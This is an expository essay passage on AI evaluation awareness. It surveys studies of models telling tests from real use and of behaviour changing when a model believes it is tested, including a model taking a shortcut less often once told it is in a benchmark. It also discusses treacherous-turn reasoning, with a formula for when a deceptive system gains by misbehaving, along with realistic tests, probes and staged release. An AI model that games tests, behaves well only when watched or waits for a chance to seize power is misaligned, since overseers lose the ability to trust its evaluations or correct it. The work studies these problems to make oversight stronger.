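Researchers have measured *test awareness*, a system's recognition that it is being tested, since about 2024. The usual method is to show a model the transcript of a conversation and ask whether it came from a test or from real use. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) did this in *EvalDetectBench* with 12 models and 746 transcripts, 413 from tests and 333 from real use. They scored each model by its AUROC, the probability that it rates a randomly chosen test transcript as more test-like than a randomly chosen real one. Random guessing gives a score of 0.5, and a perfect score is 1. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each scored higher than their company's older ones.

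Part of that score may reflect which model wrote the replies rather than an ability to recognize tests. Li and colleagues found that every model tended to rate real conversations as more genuine when a Claude model had written the replies. Which model wrote the replies accounted for about 11% of the variation in those ratings.

OpenAI's researchers found a much sharper distinction between their own tests and real conversations. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to classify its own transcripts. It identified between 98.9% and 100% of the transcripts from each of six groups of standard tests, and it mistook only 5.4% of 300,000 real ChatGPT conversations for tests. The clues were often obvious, such as exam-style questions, and some of the false alarms came from students who wanted help with assignments.

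A system that wants to avoid discovery loses only an opportunity if it mistakes real use for a test, but it could be discovered if it mistakes a test for real use. GPT-5.2 mistook a test for real use in at most 1.1% of cases in any group, and roughly once in about 10,000 runs of tests for scheming.

These figures show what models can do when asked directly. Without prompting, models notice tests less often, or at least mention them less often. GPT-5.2's written reasoning mentioned the possibility of an alignment test in 27% of the scheming tests and in 0.018% of real conversations. But a model may recognize a test without writing anything about it, so *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) looks at internal activity. In each of six models, a *probe* (a simple statistical classifier) could distinguish test prompts from real ones by reading this activity, with an AUROC above 0.7.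 *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) reports a similar internal distinction and warns that models may easily identify current deception tests as artificial.

Chow (2026) reports in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* that Chinese models went from almost no test awareness to nearly the level of American models in a few months.

Developers say that this makes their results harder to interpret. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) describes cases in which a model recognized the particular test it was taking, and says that these cases raise questions about the integrity of such tests. Schoen and Nitishinskaya write in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026) that test awareness has already influenced the results of alignment tests.

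### Whether recognition changes behavior

A model that recognizes a test may still behave as it would have otherwise, in which case its results remain valid. The evidence that recognition changes behavior is newer and less consistent than the evidence that models recognize tests.

peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, gave Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 a task that offered a tempting shortcut. The model took the shortcut in 34% of runs. After peralice added one line saying that the task belonged to a benchmark of agents' behavior, it did so in only 7%. The same line had hardly affected the previous version, Fable 5.1, whose rate went from 57% to 53%. This was a few days' work on a single task, and peralice calls it very tentative.

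A larger comparison by OpenAI researchers, *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026), found a different pattern. It studied how six models responded to warnings and restrictions during long tasks, and all six did worse in the tests than in comparable real use. Telling a model only that it was in a test made no significant difference, but a correct description of what the test measured substantially improved the results, and an incorrect one substantially worsened them.

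The two findings are compatible, because peralice's extra line also told the model what the benchmark measured. Together they suggest that what a model thinks a test is for matters more than the fact that it is being tested. They also show that a test can mislead in either direction. Li and colleagues point out that a model might behave badly in a test because it has worked out that its actions have no consequences there. The treacherous turn is the opposite case, and is more dangerous because it makes an unsafe system look safe.

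Nobody has a good estimate of how large the effect is in the most capable models. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that Anthropic judged that internal awareness of a test had shaped a real choice in 43% of its audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. But cheema complains that Anthropic gave little or no estimate of how the model's behavior changed, or even in which direction. A developer would need that estimate to put a number on r.

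### A system that always expects a test

A system might behave well whenever it believes that people are testing it. One participant in the 2010 thread asked whether its designers could build in that belief with a probability of 1.

A system that reasons by Bayes' theorem and is certain it is being tested would stay certain, since no evidence can lower a probability of exactly 1. Evidence could lower any smaller probability. For example, a system that started out 99.9999% sure it was being tested would be only about 50% sure after seeing something a million times more likely in real use than in a test.

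Besides choosing the number, developers would have to find the belief inside the system and fix it in place, but a language model does not store its beliefs as an editable list of probabilities. The system would have to explain away everything it saw in the real world as part of the test, and still reason well enough to be useful. A treacherous system behaves well in order to be released, so if it were certain the test would never end, it would have no reason to behave well unless it expected its developers to punish or alter it for misbehaving. A system that believed its patients were imaginary might also treat them carelessly.

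A modern version of the idea changes the system's surroundings instead of its belief. In *Plan B for Alignment*, Brazilek and Ornament (2026) consider a system that behaves as if it were in a test until it is sure it is not. More realistic tests would not catch this system, because it waits for positive evidence of real use. They propose making real use look more like a test, so that the system never becomes sure enough to act.

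How sure the system would have to be that a situation is real before misbehaving depends on what it stands to gain and lose. Suppose it gains G by misbehaving in a real situation and loses L by misbehaving in a test. It does better to misbehave only if the probability that the situation is real exceeds L / (G + L). If the loss is 99 times the gain, it needs to be more than 99% sure, so a little doubt will deter it. If the gain is 99 times the loss, it will misbehave if it is more than 1% sure. Doubt is therefore a better defense against petty cheating than against an attempt to take control of the world, where the gain could be enormous.

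### Testing in pieces and at small scale

Tyler hoped developers could avoid relying on one big test by testing the parts of a system separately and trying small versions first. Testing parts works well when each part behaves the same alone as in the whole system and the testers know what a failure looks like. Much of a harness meets these conditions. For example, a developer can test the power cutoff switch thousands of times without any AI present. Testers can also turn a known failure into a test that every later version has to pass.

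Some faults appear only when parts interact. A program with 50 parts has 1,225 possible pairs and 19,600 possible groups of three, and testing each part alone checks none of these combinations. A language model is even harder to test part by part, because training shapes the whole network at once and nobody can isolate the component responsible for honesty to test it separately.

Testing a small version is informative when engineers know how the property they are testing changes with size. If every dimension of a bridge becomes ten times larger, its weight grows a thousandfold but the cross-sectional area of each beam grows only a hundredfold, so the stress from its own weight is ten times greater. An engineer with a scale model can correct for this. AI researchers have no such formula for how a system's goals change with size.

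Abilities can also seem to appear suddenly. Suppose a task has 100 steps and any mistake means failure. A system that gets each step right 90% of the time will finish about once in 38,000 attempts, so testers will probably conclude that it can't do the task. At 99% per step it will finish 37% of the time, and at 99.9% about 90%. Testers who measured the steps separately could predict this improvement, provided that they had thought of the ability and knew which steps it needs.

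*AI Safety Seems Hard to Measure*, an essay about why good test results can mislead, compares safety research on weak systems to studying human medicine using only mice. The essay predicts that this problem will be temporary because researchers will eventually have systems that can deceive and manipulate. It warns that they may not have long to study them. The prediction has partly come true, but results from one version may not apply even to the next. A tester who had worked only with Fable 5.1 would have concluded that mentioning a benchmark barely affected its behavior. Researchers trying to predict how a system far more capable than any human would behave can test only weaker systems.

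### Why cars are easier to test

According to the same essay, it would be better if AI safety were more like car safety, where test failures are easy to see and society survives the ones that the tests miss. Manufacturers run crash tests on a new model, and drivers then try it on quiet roads, where a steering fault will probably show up. If a fault still gets through, the worst result is usually a handful of accidents, after which the manufacturer recalls the car and changes the design.

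Even cars have failed to meet the first condition when someone designed them to cheat. In 2015, Volkswagen admitted fitting about 11 million diesel cars with software that could recognize a laboratory emissions test. On the road, some of the cars emitted up to 40 times the US limit for nitrogen oxides. More laboratory tests of the same kind would not have revealed this. Researchers found the discrepancy by measuring the cars' exhaust on the road.

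That remedy depended on the second condition. The extra pollution harmed people, but inspectors could still examine the cars, and the company could repair them or buy them back. With a superintelligence, the most important failure might come only after people had lost the power to correct it. The essay compares this to King Lear, who judges his daughters by how they treat him while he still has a kingdom to give away.

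### Tests that resemble real use

If models recognize tests by their artificial look, developers can try to make tests that look real. Williams and colleagues took real ChatGPT conversations with identifying details removed, cut each one off after a user's message, and had a new model write the next reply. GPT-5.2 classified 5.1% of these simulated conversations as tests, about the same as the 5.4% for real ones.

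The simulations also predicted behavior fairly well. The researchers compared forecasts with real use for several models in the GPT-5 series. They fixed the forecasts for GPT-5.4 before looking at the real-use data, but worked in retrospect for earlier models. When the frequency of some kind of prohibited content changed by a factor of at least 1.5 from one model to another, the simulations predicted the direction correctly in 12 of 13 cases, compared with 7 of 13 for a set of deliberately difficult prompts. In the worst error for GPT-5.4, however, one form of deception was 21 times as common as forecast.

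Simulating an agent is harder because its tools depend on files and services that change over time. Williams and colleagues used another model to imitate the tools' responses. When the simulating model had no additional information, a judge model picked the imitation as the real record in only 11.6% of comparisons. When the simulating model could consult the original records, the code and read-only services, the rate rose to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

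Realistic tests still miss rare failures. If a catastrophic failure happens once in 10 million conversations, a simulation of a million has less than a 10% chance of including it, but a service that handles 100 million conversations a day would have about ten. Old conversations also reflect what people asked of earlier models, so they may not bring out abilities that only the new one has. A conversation about homework would not reveal a system that is waiting for a chance to seize power, because it offers no such chance. To test for that directly, developers would have to give the system real power, or a fake opportunity convincing enough to fool a system smarter than they are.

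### Examining the model's internals

A developer who could read a system's goals directly would not have to rely on its behavior. Researchers can do a little of this. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, a talk published by the research organization FAR.AI, describes an experiment in which researchers weakened patterns of activity inside Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 that were associated with fake or suspicious content. The model then misbehaved more and mentioned much less often that it was being tested. This suggests that its awareness of the test had caused some of its good behavior, although weakening those patterns may have had other effects too.

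Examining a system's internals can add information even if the system passes every behavioral test. Suppose the examination flags half of all unsafe systems and 5% of safe ones. In the worst case of the earlier example, where passing the behavioral tests leaves a 10% risk, passing this examination too would lower the estimated risk to about 5.5%. These figures are invented. To measure the real ones, researchers would need confirmed examples of superintelligent systems that only pretend to be safe, and they have none. They can train a probe on weaker models, but they cannot be sure it will work on a system that represents its goals differently.

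The instruments also need the same protection as trustworthy logs. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026), Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute, which tests models before release, tracked the properties that let people follow what an AI agent is doing. They found that many of these properties are weakening, some faster than they had expected.

### Releasing the system gradually

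A developer can also release an AI in stages and watch for trouble at each one. Ofria eventually solved the problem of the digital organisms this way, by tracking how fast they copied themselves in their normal environment and removing any that outpaced their ancestors.

OpenAI paused internal use of a new long-running model after several incidents and built new tests from the failures it had observed. Improving the model's results on those tests also led to safer behavior in real use, which is evidence that tests based on real incidents measure something that matters. In November 2026, Anthropic released one model in two forms. Everyone can use Fable, which has strong safeguards for cybersecurity and biology, while organizations have to apply for Mythos (Anthropic, *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2*, 2026). This limits what people can do with the model while the company gains experience,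 but Anthropic designed it to prevent misuse, not to find out whether the model has goals of its own.

Gradual release works best against faults that appear early. A system that is waiting for a better opportunity will behave well at each step, and that record will encourage people to give it more freedom. Gradual release still helps if the system acts before it is strong enough or makes small mistakes along the way, because people can respond while they still have control. OpenAI could pause its model because it was still used only inside the company. A developer who publishes a model's weights, the numbers that define it, immediately gives up the ability to pause it, since anyone can keep a copy.
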